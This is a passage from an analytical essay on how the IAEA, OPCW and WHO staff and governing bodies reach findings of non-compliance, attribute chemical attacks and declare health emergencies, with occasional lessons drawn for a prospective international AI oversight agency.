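A comparison with Romania supports him. The Board found Romania in non-compliance over an undeclared experiment that had produced about 100 milligrams of plutonium, even though the experiment was seven years old and the government that reported it cooperated fully. The obvious difference is that Romania's new rulers wanted the finding. ElBaradei thought they had asked for the inspection to discredit the Communist president they had replaced. South Korea's government did not want a finding of non-compliance, and by 2004 everyone knew that one could have serious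 consequences.

The Board has never defined non-compliance, which makes such differences hard to challenge. Peter Jenkins, a former British member of the Board, found that the cases it thought worth reporting had in common undeclared work related to material for bombs, deliberate concealment, and grounds to suspect that the state wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons. He still opposed writing a definition, because a dangerous case might fall outside it and because governments would lose the freedom to wait while diplomats talked. That freedom explains why governments like the present arrangement, but it will not reassure a state that expects to be treated less patiently than South Korea was.

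### Syria and the special inspection that nobody requested

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The United States waited until April 2008 to give the agency intelligence suggesting that the building had been a nuclear reactor that was not yet operating. Heinonen, by then head of the inspections department, led a team there in June. Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. It said that the old building had been used to make missiles, but it produced no documents and would not show the inspectors the debris. Samples from the site contained particles of chemically processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs. Syria then refused further visits.

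The agency had a stronger tool, the special inspection. The director-general can request one without the Board's approval to get access beyond routine visits, including to undeclared sites. Romania had invited one in 1992. In February 1993 Hans Blix, ElBaradei's predecessor, asked North Korea for one, and it refused. Blix went to the Board, which viewed American satellite images of the suspected waste site in a closed meeting and backed him unanimously. North Korea announced in March that it was leaving the NPT, and on April 1 the Board found it in non-compliance. Requesting a special inspection is therefore useful even if the state refuses, because the refusal gives the Board something definite to rule on.

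Heinonen favoured asking for a special inspection in Syria. ElBaradei saw "no obvious legal basis" for it, which Findlay finds odd given how much evidence there was and how little Syria had explained. The agency continued to hesitate under Yukiya Amano, who became director-general in 2009. A British government adviser warned him that he could not "slay too many dragons at once", meaning that he was already dealing with Iran.

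Syria had also refused an ordinary inspection of a small research reactor in Damascus, where inspectors had found more unexplained uranium. At a briefing for the Board in February 2010, the agency's legal adviser said that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations". American diplomats reported that he had stopped himself partway through the word "violation". Heinonen said privately that he would have called it non-compliance. But he also told the Americans that he would need to see strong support for the ordinary inspection before he believed governments would back a special one. A senior official was therefore judging what member states would support before deciding what to ask for.

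In May 2011 Amano sent the Board a nine-page report which concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it. The building's features were comparable to those of a North Korean reactor, the site had suitable cooling water and electricity, and the building could not have served the purpose that Syria claimed. Yousry Abushady, a section head in the inspections department, insisted that such a reactor was impossible there, but his colleagues overruled him after hearing his case. Amano called the conclusion the agency's "best assessment" and did not describe Syria's conduct as non-compliance, a breach or a violation.

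On June 9, the Board ruled by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, that building the reactor in secret and withholding its design was non-compliance, and it reported Syria to the Security Council. It did not rely on paragraph 19 or on any missing material. The staff had provided a probability, and the governments on the Board decided it was high enough to support a finding of non-compliance.

Bruno Pellaud, an earlier head of inspections, welcomed this as a new tool but thought that Syria's refusal of a special inspection would have made a stronger case. He may well be right, since governments can disagree about whether "very likely" is likely enough, while a refusal is hard to deny. Russia, which voted against the resolution, avoided the question of evidence and argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. By October 2015 the Security Council had still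 taken no action.

### Who edits the inspectors' drafts

Inspectors and analysts draft these reports, and the director-general approves the final text and sends it to the Board. Former officials disagree about how much he should change the drafts. By one account in Findlay's study, Blix consulted so widely beforehand that he didn't need to alter them. ElBaradei believed that compliance cases were more than technical questions, so he had the inspections department send early drafts to his office, where the number of advisers grew from five to ten.

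Heinonen complains that the resulting delays gave guilty states time to fix the problem before inspectors returned. He and Carlson also say that inspectors found early signs of violations by Iran that ElBaradei did not consider convincing enough to report. Inspectors had found freshly repainted and retiled rooms at a workshop in Tehran, and John Bolton, then the US official in charge of arms control, accused ElBaradei of "deleting many revealing details" from the 2003 report that followed.

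Tariq Rauf defends ElBaradei, saying he never substantially altered a report. ElBaradei made the department justify its recommendations and sometimes suggested waiting until a case was clearer. Findlay points out that, by Bolton's own account, ElBaradei did tell the Board some of what the inspectors had found in Tehran. The contrast with Blix is also overstated, since in 1997 Blix shortened a list of open questions about Iraq's nuclear programme because he thought some of them "very petty", although the Americans wanted more of them kept.

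Outsiders can't settle this without the drafts, and most of the witnesses took part in the quarrels they describe. But the procedure is flawed even if ElBaradei's edits were all sensible, because the Board may see only the director-general's view and never learn that inspectors believed the evidence showed a violation. An AI agency could require the inspectors' own summary to accompany the director-general's report. Accused governments would then quote every dissent, as Syria could have quoted Abushady, but the council would at least know how sure the staff were.

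### Iran from 2024 to 2026

The present dispute with Iran began in November 2024, when the Board asked Rafael Grossi, the current director-general, for a comprehensive report on uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. He delivered it on May 31, 2025. The staff concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but they had no credible indication that such a programme was still running. Nineteen of the Board's 35 members voted on June 12 to find Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated fully with the investigation.

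Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing its nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Israel must have planned an operation of that size well before the vote, so the vote is very unlikely to have caused it. But the timing made it easy to portray the agency's work as preparation for war, and neither the staff nor the Board could control how a government used their findings.

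Before the strikes, the staff had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. This was the material that worried them most, and they have been unable to verify the stockpile since the strikes, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Iran has admitted inspectors to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor but has sent no updated reports on its nuclear material, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A second war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again.

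In June 2026 the Board demanded access to Iranian nuclear facilities and an account of the remaining enriched uranium (Israel National News, *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities*, 2026). It also found Iran in non-compliance again. On September 9 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The vote came fifteen months after the first finding, although under the statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance.

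Iran, Russia and China replied in a joint statement that the decision lacked a legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that there had been no non-compliance, because the attacks had created the situation the Board was condemning. He also pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. In November, Iran's envoy in Vienna objected that holding Iran responsible for the gaps in monitoring confused cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet PressTV.

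The agency has responded to the charge of Western bias by insisting on the agreement. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In a report to the Board the following month, he asked only for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The September resolution praised the agency's independence, but the United States, Britain, France and Germany had sponsored it, so the praise does little to answer the charge.

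Iran does not dispute that inspectors have been unable to enter the bombed sites, only who is responsible. Paragraph 19 allows the Board to act whenever the agency cannot verify, whatever the reason. Another part of the model agreement does allow for danger. Carlson, writing before the wars, noted that a state may have good reason to close a site for a limited time, for instance after a major safety problem. The state must then promptly work out with the agency another way for the inspectors to do their job. No state had used that provision by 2022.

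By this test, Iran's case is mixed. Unexploded bombs and the threat of new strikes are good reasons to keep inspectors out of a ruined plant, but weaker reasons to withhold written accounts of the uranium. Even so, a government under attack may not want to disclose where its uranium is.

### Access, votes and vetoes

Findlay defends the separation because it helps the staff keep a reputation for neutrality while governments take responsibility for the ruling. Iran's earlier case supports him. After the Board reported it to the Security Council in 2006, Iran stopped applying a voluntary protocol that had given inspectors wider access, but it kept admitting them under its basic agreement. By 2015 only Japan was receiving more inspections. North Korea, which Blix himself had accused of non-compliance, left the agency in 1994. Two cases can't isolate the effect of staff using the term "non-compliance",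 and North Korea probably had more to hide. Since June 2025 the staff's neutrality has protected their access much less, even though it was governments that passed the resolution and carried out the bombing.

Separating reporting from ruling has not made the Board's rulings less political. Support for its findings fell from 31 votes on Iraq to 17 on Syria, which Findlay treats as evidence of growing politicization. Differences in the evidence may explain part of the fall, since the case against Iraq was overwhelming and Syria's reactor was gone. The decline also seems to have stopped, with 19 votes against Iran in June 2025 and 23 for reporting it to the Security Council in September 2026. What happens after a ruling depends even more on the great powers. The Board's 2006 report on Iran led to Security Council sanctions within the year, but the Arms Control Association considers action unlikely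 after the 2026 vote because Russia and China oppose it.

Paragraph 19 is probably the part of this system most worth copying for an AI agency. In the invented case of the undeclared training run, the staff could not prove that the run had crossed the threshold, but without the lost job records they also could not verify that it had stayed below it. Under a clause modelled on paragraph 19, the council could act on that failure to verify, which would give governments a strong reason to make their companies keep records.

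The clause would also have to address Iran's objection. A government might lose its logs in a cyberattack by the state accusing it, or close a data centre to inspectors because it expects an air strike. If the treaty treated these cases as ordinary refusals to cooperate, an attacker could put its rival in breach by destroying the evidence.

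## How the OPCW's staff came to name perpetrators

When a state keeps nuclear inspectors out, the IAEA's Board can act on the refusal itself. That approach is of little use after a chemical attack in a civil war, when governments may all accept that gas killed people but the army and the rebels blame each other. A council cannot hold a state responsible until somebody works out who released the gas. The OPCW's staff had no mandate of their own to identify attackers until June 2018, when the member states gave them one over Russia's objections.

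### A mission that could not say who

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared a stockpile, which was shipped abroad in 2014 to be destroyed. Reports of new attacks soon followed, and in April 2014 the director-general set up the Fact-Finding Mission to look into them. Its mandate was only to confirm whether anyone had used chemical weapons (Masterson, 2020, *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*). The mission could report that a sample contained sarin, but not who had used it, which was what governments most wanted to know.

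The limit on naming perpetrators was partly artificial. A witness's account of a gas cylinder falling from a helicopter is also strong evidence that the government dropped it, because the rebels had no air force.

In August 2015 the Security Council filled the gap by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together and which could name those responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, voted for it. The joint body blamed the Syrian government for four of the six attacks it investigated. In October 2017 Russia vetoed renewing the body's mandate, and days later the body held Syria responsible for a sarin attack that had killed about 100 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia blocked renewal again in November, and the joint body closed. That left nobody with the job of naming a culprit in 33 incidents where the Fact-Finding Mission would find that a chemical weapon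 had been used or had likely been used.

### The vote of June 27, 2018

No country has a veto in the OPCW, so supporters of the joint body turned there to have its task continued. Britain and 30 other countries put a draft decision to a special session of the conference. Paragraph 10 of the draft required the secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of attacks in Syria in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were likely used and the joint body had not issued a report. The conference defeated five amendments and adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

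Substantive Conference decisions need the support of two-thirds of the members that vote for or against, which here meant 71 of 106. Russia pointed out that 111 of the OPCW's 193 members had not supported the decision, but the convention doesn't count members that abstain or are absent. States that dislike a proposal but don't want to defend Syria can therefore avoid voting either way.

### How the team works

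The secretariat then created the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. The team is part of the secretariat, answers to the director-general, and may not take instructions from any government. According to OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019), the people in the team or supporting it were nationals of thirteen countries, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council.

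The team chooses its own cases. It began with nine, picked mainly for the number of casualties and how much evidence existed or was likely to turn up. Investigators then interview witnesses, trace flight paths, examine the remains of munitions and send samples to outside laboratories. They have to consider any explanations the accused government offers, but they cannot force anyone to hand over evidence or let them in.

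The team names a perpetrator only if there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that it was involved. The team's first report defined this as enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" it. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* traces the phrase to the statute of the International Criminal Court, whose judges apply it when they issue an arrest warrant but require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The joint body had graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. The team uses a single level, so readers cannot tell from a conclusion's wording whether the evidence barely met the standard or far exceeded it.

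A fairly low standard makes sense for an investigation if somebody else will weigh the case again before imposing a penalty, as this arrangement assumes. The team says it establishes who did what but has no authority to make "final findings of non-compliance", and that the OPCW's governing bodies decide the legal consequences. Its reports go to the council and the UN Secretary-General. It also passes evidence to a UN body that prepares files for criminal courts.

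### From Ltamenah to the suspension of Syria's rights

The first report, of April 8, 2020, covered three attacks in one week of March 2017 on Ltamenah, a rebel-held town in western Syria. The team concluded that Syrian air force jets from Shayrat airbase had dropped sarin bombs on March 24 and 30, and that a helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof on March 25. The three attacks affected at least 106 people. The team ruled out theft of the weapons by rebels or rogue units. It said such attacks needed orders from the top of the armed forces, though it could not establish the exact chain of command.

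The chemical evidence was the hardest to dispute. Syria had made its sarin from a precursor with a particular impurity, and OPCW laboratories still held samples of that precursor from the stockpile Syria had given up. The sarin from Ltamenah matched those samples. An AI agency trying to trace an illegal model to its developer would probably need similar reference material, such as chip registers or model fingerprints that members had deposited before anyone was accused.

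On July 9, 2020, the council approved a decision on the report by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Substantive decisions need the votes of two-thirds of all 41 council members, or 28, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If two of the supporters had abstained, the decision would have failed with 27 votes in favour and only 3 against.

The council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites where it had made and stored the Ltamenah weapons, declare all the chemical weapons it still held, and settle the open questions about its original declaration. It also ordered inspections of the two airbases twice a year. Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*, calls this the OPCW's most formal finding of a violation since the convention took effect. Yet the council repeated the team's own wording, that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria had used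 chemical weapons. That standard was meant for opening a case, but it became the basis for punishing a state without any other body first applying a stricter one.

Syria did none of the three things. On April 21, 2021, the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office in the organization. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. No OPCW member had received such a penalty before. Syria remained a party to the convention, kept all its duties under it and could still attend meetings. *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Meijer, 2026) describes the suspension as largely symbolic.

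### Whether the convention allows it

Russia's legal objection was that none of the OPCW's organs had a mandate to say who had violated the convention, and that members would have to amend the treaty to create one. It added that only the Security Council could coerce a state, and that attributing blame was an essential part of that power. Ecuador took a milder view and wanted members to make any decision that might amount to an amendment by consensus. China also holds that attribution goes beyond the convention.

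Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, sets out the objection in full. An international organization has only the powers its members have given it, and he argues that winning a vote cannot create new ones. He accepts that the convention describes the OPCW's purpose broadly, but he thinks verifying what chemical weapons a state possesses, as inspectors do, is a different kind of task from attribution, which concerns what the state did in a particular battle. He also points out that the convention requires the staff to take unresolved doubts about compliance to the council, whereas the 2018 decision, in his view, sends such matters back to the staff.

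Supporters can reply that the convention bans the use of chemical weapons as well as their possession, and requires the conference to "review compliance" with both bans. It also says that the secretariat shall carry out functions "delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council". Under its annex on investigating alleged use, inspectors must report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons, and paragraph 10 of the 2018 decision also uses the word "origin". The team's reports do go to the council, where Orakhelashvili says doubts about compliance belong. The United States also argued that OPCW staff had already done this work for the joint body.

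The reply is stronger on the text. Orakhelashvili himself concedes that identifying who is responsible is not coercion, and so is not inherently reserved to the Security Council. That concession removes much of Russia's case. He also objects to the decision because the OPCW never thought attribution essential when Iraq used chemical weapons "in early 1990s", but the OPCW did not exist until 1997.

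One of his objections is harder to answer. He asks what would happen if the staff got a case wrong and the conference lacked the votes to say so. Under the 2018 decision, governments receive the team's reports "for their consideration" and do not vote on whether to accept them. A mistaken finding would therefore stand by default, and the accused state could not challenge it in court.

### The Douma dispute

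This problem arose in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus where dozens of people died on April 7, 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before inspectors had reached the town. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon there.

Two inspectors who had worked on the case disagreed with the OPCW's findings. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had written an assessment of the two gas cylinders found in the buildings, and someone leaked his assessment in May 2019. He thought it more probable that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. If he was right, the rebels who held the town had presumably staged the scene. The second inspector had complained in a 2018 email that managers had rewritten the draft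 interim report in a way that misrepresented the evidence. He objected that they had left out how small the traces of chlorine compounds were and cut a discussion of whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. Both men said that the OPCW had suppressed their views. José Bustani, whom the member states had removed as director-general in 2002, took their side.

The OPCW's inquiry into the leaks reported in February 2020 that both inspectors had breached confidentiality. It said Henderson had played a minor supporting role and had not belonged to the mission, which he disputed. It also said the second inspector had left the organization before most of the analysis took place. Fernando Arias, then director-general, stood by the mission's report and said the two inspectors could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

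The inquiry into who leaked Henderson's assessment could not show whether the cylinders had fallen from the sky. The mission had a better answer to him in the engineering studies it had commissioned from outside experts in three countries, which supported its view of the cylinders. But its published report did not set out Henderson's assessment or explain why his colleagues rejected it, so he and his supporters could present the leak as revealing something hidden.

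The Investigation and Identification Team reinvestigated the case and reported on January 27, 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders on two apartment buildings and that the chlorine had killed 43 people, whom it had identified by name. The team used new modelling of the impacts and new chemical analysis to test the theory that someone had staged the attack, and concluded that the evidence did not support it. This is a much better reply to Henderson than the inquiry was, and the team's account is more convincing than his on the physical evidence. The report came almost four years after his assessment leaked, and by then few people who distrusted the OPCW were likely to change their minds.

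The team has also blamed a party other than Syria's government. In February 2024 it found that Islamic State fighters had used mustard gas in the town of Marea in 2015. It would have had little reason to investigate that attack if its only aim were to blame the government.

### After Assad

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024. The new government accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including the team's, and let inspectors in. On January 21, 2026, the team published its fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The OPCW (2026) report concludes that an air force helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital, injuring 35 people whom the team could name. This was the team's first investigation with Syria's cooperation. Investigators had full access to the country and to official documents, and they reached the same kind of conclusion as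 they had from outside Syria.

That is some support for the earlier reports, though the new rulers had fought Assad and had reasons to welcome a finding against him, as Romania's new rulers had with their former president in 1992. Physical evidence is harder to dismiss, and OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. Arias said this confirmed what the secretariat had reported since 2014, that the old government had withheld information about its programme (quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*).

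The discovery vindicates the staff who had doubted Syria's declaration. It makes the team's accusations more plausible but does not prove them. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, but that attack took place before Syria joined the convention and is outside the team's remit. Russia was not persuaded, and its delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and was rushing to assign blame, according to the UN summary.

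Governments then had to decide when to give Syria its rights back. The 2021 decision had left this largely to the staff, because the rights would return once the director-general reported that Syria had completed all the measures the council had demanded in 2020. In May 2026 the director-general was still reporting that Syria had completed none of them. A hundred or more suspected sites needed checking, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and inspectors had left the country for several weeks because of the war with Iran. Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubted that a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible (quoted in Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

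So in November 2025 the conference changed the test, letting the council decide on reinstatement "taking into account any progress made", and declared that this set no precedent. Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, and on July 9 the council restored its rights by consensus. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that ten days before that decision, 19 of the 26 questions the staff had raised about the original declaration were still open.

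This was an ordinary use of the members' power to take back what they had delegated, and probably the best outcome for the staff too. The members wanted to reward a cooperative government before it had met the conditions. They could have pressed the director-general to report that it had met them, but they made the political judgment themselves and left the factual record unchanged. By November 2026 a new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, could report that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

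### What naming did to the staff's authority

One model of advice and delegation predicts that it matters little who formally makes a yes-or-no ruling, because a council that trusts its staff will follow their advice anyway. The Syrian record partly contradicts this. From 2014 the Fact-Finding Mission reported repeated attacks without naming a perpetrator, and the OPCW suspended nobody's rights. In November 2016, after the joint body had named Syria, the council adopted a decision on that body's reports. After the team named Syria in 2020, the council acted within three months and the conference within about a year. Governments kept the formal power to rule throughout, but the staff were allowed to conclude more, and that was enough to get a divided membership to act together.

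Individual governments behaved differently. The United States bombed Syria after Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and again after Douma, without waiting for international staff to name a perpetrator. It relied on its own intelligence, so we can infer little from its conduct about how far it trusted the OPCW.

The conference votes suggest that the staff did not lose support by being blunt. Votes against fell from 24 in 2018 to 15 in 2021, while votes in favour rose from 82 to 87. Abstentions also grew, though, and support rose only from 62 to 64 percent of the members taking part. The first vote was also about the staff's mandate and the second about penalising Syria, and some states that had doubted the mandate may still have thought that Syria deserved a penalty. Even so, the OPCW votes show no drop like the earlier fall in support for non-compliance findings at the IAEA.

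The staff also lost little access by naming Syria, because they had little to begin with. OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) describes more than 11 years of obstruction by the old government, most of it before the team's first report. An agency risks losing far more access if it accuses a state that has been admitting inspectors, as Iran did for years. The OPCW did lose Russia's cooperation on Syria, though Russia had turned against attribution before the team existed.

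On balance, the staff gained authority by naming perpetrators, but conditions were unusually favourable. The evidence was strong, the accused state had few allies, and its one powerful ally, Russia, could not veto OPCW decisions. Russia lost its council seat in a 2023 election, and the OPCW (2026) record of the March 2026 session lists it as an observer.

Member states also limited where the power would apply. In the 2018 decision, they condemned chemical attacks in Iraq, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and Syria, but in paragraph 10 they told the staff to identify perpetrators only in Syria. The British case was the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, for which Britain blamed Russia. Members of an AI agency might similarly let the staff name a developer in a small country but keep American and Chinese cases for themselves.

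## How the WHO director-general declares a health emergency

The OPCW's staff may name an attacker, but governments vote on how to respond. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the director-general alone decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". This power comes from the International Health Regulations, which the WHO's members rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. The regulations now have 197 parties and, unlike a treaty, take effect for every member that does not object by a deadline.

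### From the first report to the declaration

A government must tell the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that may be such an emergency. WHO staff can also follow up reports from other sources, but they must first ask the government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If it turns down the WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is large enough, the staff should tell other countries what they know. Until recently the text said only that they "may" do so, as the marked-up version in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows.

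Under Article 12, the director-general must then judge whether the event is extraordinary, whether it endangers other countries through the spread of disease, and whether it may need a coordinated international response. If he thinks so, he consults the government of the affected country. If they agree, he asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. He makes the final decision in both cases. The government can put its case to the committee, but it cannot postpone the meeting or veto his decision.

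The director-general also picks the committee from a roster of experts. He decides who is on the roster, except that each state can have one expert added on request. One committee member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. He has to send every government the committee's views along with his decision, so governments learn when he has gone against his experts, whereas the IAEA's Board may never hear that inspectors disagreed with their director-general.

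After declaring an emergency, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or keeping borders open. They expire after three months unless he renews them. The text of the regulations that accompanies the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines them as "non-binding advice". Governments may go further than he recommends. A government that turns travellers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must generally send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can then ask it to reconsider, but cannot overrule it.

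### A week's delay over COVID-19

The Emergency Committee first discussed the new coronavirus on January 22, 2020, and its members disagreed about whether it was an emergency. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called them back the next day, after China had announced new containment measures in Wuhan. Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. The committee was still split, though the WHO (2020) statement on the meeting does not give a vote count. It advised against declaring an emergency for the time being, and Tedros followed its advice.

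By January 30 China had 7,711 confirmed cases, and 18 other countries had 83 between them. Confirmed cases had risen almost fourteenfold in a week, though wider testing probably explains part of the increase. The committee now agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one that day. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by January 22.

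An earlier declaration might not have changed much. The same panel found that many countries did little in February, after WHO had already declared the emergency. Governments also ignored the advice that came with the declaration. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) records that the committee recommended no travel or trade restriction. But virtually all countries went on to use travel measures, according to *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023).

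Several committee members had thought January 23 was too early to declare an emergency because of the declaration's "restrictive and binary nature". The definition of an emergency does not mention whether declaring one would be too drastic, so these members were weighing the effects of a declaration as well as the facts of the outbreak. The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

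Such a level would alert governments sooner but make them wait longer for the full alarm. Suppose an outbreak will do 10 units of harm if it is real and nobody acts. The full alarm prevents all of that harm but does 10 units of harm if it is false. If this is the only alarm, the director-general should sound it whenever the probability of a real emergency is above 50 percent. A milder alert that prevents 6 of the 10 units and does only 2 units of harm if false is better than silence above 25 percent, and better than the full alarm up to about 67 percent. Adding the milder alert is worthwhile only if governments act on it.

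### Overruling the committee on mpox

In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox. Tedros accepted the advice, and many epidemiologists criticized him for it. When the committee met again on July 21, 72 countries had reported 14,533 cases since January, with five deaths, according to the WHO (2022) report on the meeting. Fifteen of the 16 members took part, of whom nine opposed a declaration and six supported it.

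Tedros declared an emergency on July 23, which no WHO leader had done before without the committee's agreement (DW's *Monkeypox*, 2022). He said the virus was spreading through "new modes of transmission about which we understand too little". Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar at Georgetown University, called the committee's division "baffling" and thought the outbreak clearly met every criterion (quoted in EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*). Gostin has the better case on the wording, since the definition does not require an outbreak to kill many people. The vote also shows that a director-general can choose the committee's members and still not get the answer he wants.

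The same director-general deferred to a divided committee in 2020 and overruled one in 2022. He may have been more cautious in 2020 because he still wanted re-election, whereas members had re-elected him to his second and last term two months before the mpox declaration. But the criticism he had received over COVID-19 and his June decision could explain the change equally well.

Neither the COVID-19 declaration nor the mpox declaration shows what the director-general would do if a powerful government openly objected. The WHO's statements from January 2020 report China's data but not its view on a declaration. On January 30 the committee stressed that the declaration should be seen "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". The director-general might have welcomed that language because he feared China, or only because he needed China to admit the experts the WHO was about to send.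 Mpox had spread to 72 countries, so no single government could claim that the declaration was aimed at it.

### The pandemic emergency level and the 2026 Ebola declaration

In June 2024 the WHO's members amended the regulations and created a new level of alarm. They put it above the existing one and rejected a proposal for an early alert below it, so the change did not give the committee of January 2020 what it had asked for. A "pandemic emergency" is an international health emergency that comes from a communicable disease and also meets four conditions:

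- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of causing it.
- It requires rapid, fair and closer international coordination that involves the whole of government and society.

The director-general also decides whether to declare a pandemic emergency, after the same procedure. The amendments that created this category took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025. Eleven rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would then withdraw the rejection. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to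 have had political reasons, chiefly a concern that the regulations interfere with national sovereignty. It is not clear what declaring a pandemic emergency would mean for a country that has not accepted the category.

Tedros first had to choose between the two levels in May 2026, during an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The outbreak came from the Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists the figures he had: eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital. Eight of the first 13 samples tested positive, which suggested that the real outbreak was much larger. On May 17 he declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

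He declared the emergency before the Emergency Committee had met, which no director-general had done before. According to the WHO (2026) text of his remarks, he had consulted both countries' health ministers and thought the situation urgent. The committee met on May 19 and agreed with him on both points, so going first gained him about two days. It also made his statement slightly less accurate at first, because the first version included a confirmed case in Kinshasa. The WHO withdrew that case the same day, after a further test came back negative.

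It is arguable whether the director-general may declare an emergency before the committee has advised him. Article 12 says that when he and the affected states agree there is an emergency, he asks the committee about recommendations, which implies that he can decide on the emergency first. But another paragraph of the same article requires him to consider the committee's advice when he determines whether there is an emergency, and on May 17 he had none. Both governments and then the committee supported him, so nobody had much reason to press the point, but a government that opposed a declaration would have one.

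Later events supported his judgment that the outbreak was serious. By November 17 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed 11,613 cases, including 5,678 deaths, and the virus had reached Kenya and Nigeria, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Tedros extended the emergency the next day on the committee's advice. He had last reviewed the higher level in August, when he and the committee agreed that the epidemic still did not meet its criteria (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). The new top level may make the older declaration easier to use, because the older one no longer means that the world faces the worst kind of outbreak, but one quick declaration is too little evidence to tell.

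### Whether states accept the power because it does not bind them

States may tolerate one person having so much power because they can disregard his recommendations. Nearly all of them departed from the WHO's travel advice during the pandemic. Consistent with this, they later kept the director-general's power to declare emergencies and added a second label for him to use, but gave nobody the power to make governments follow his advice. The United States and the European Union wanted a mechanism to check compliance with the regulations, but the negotiations produced a committee that can only help and consult. States agreed to support the WHO's emergency response, though only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

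The binding duties that states accepted are mostly to inform and explain. States must report outbreaks, answer questions and justify border closures. A declaration also legally frees the WHO to share information that a government gave it in confidence.

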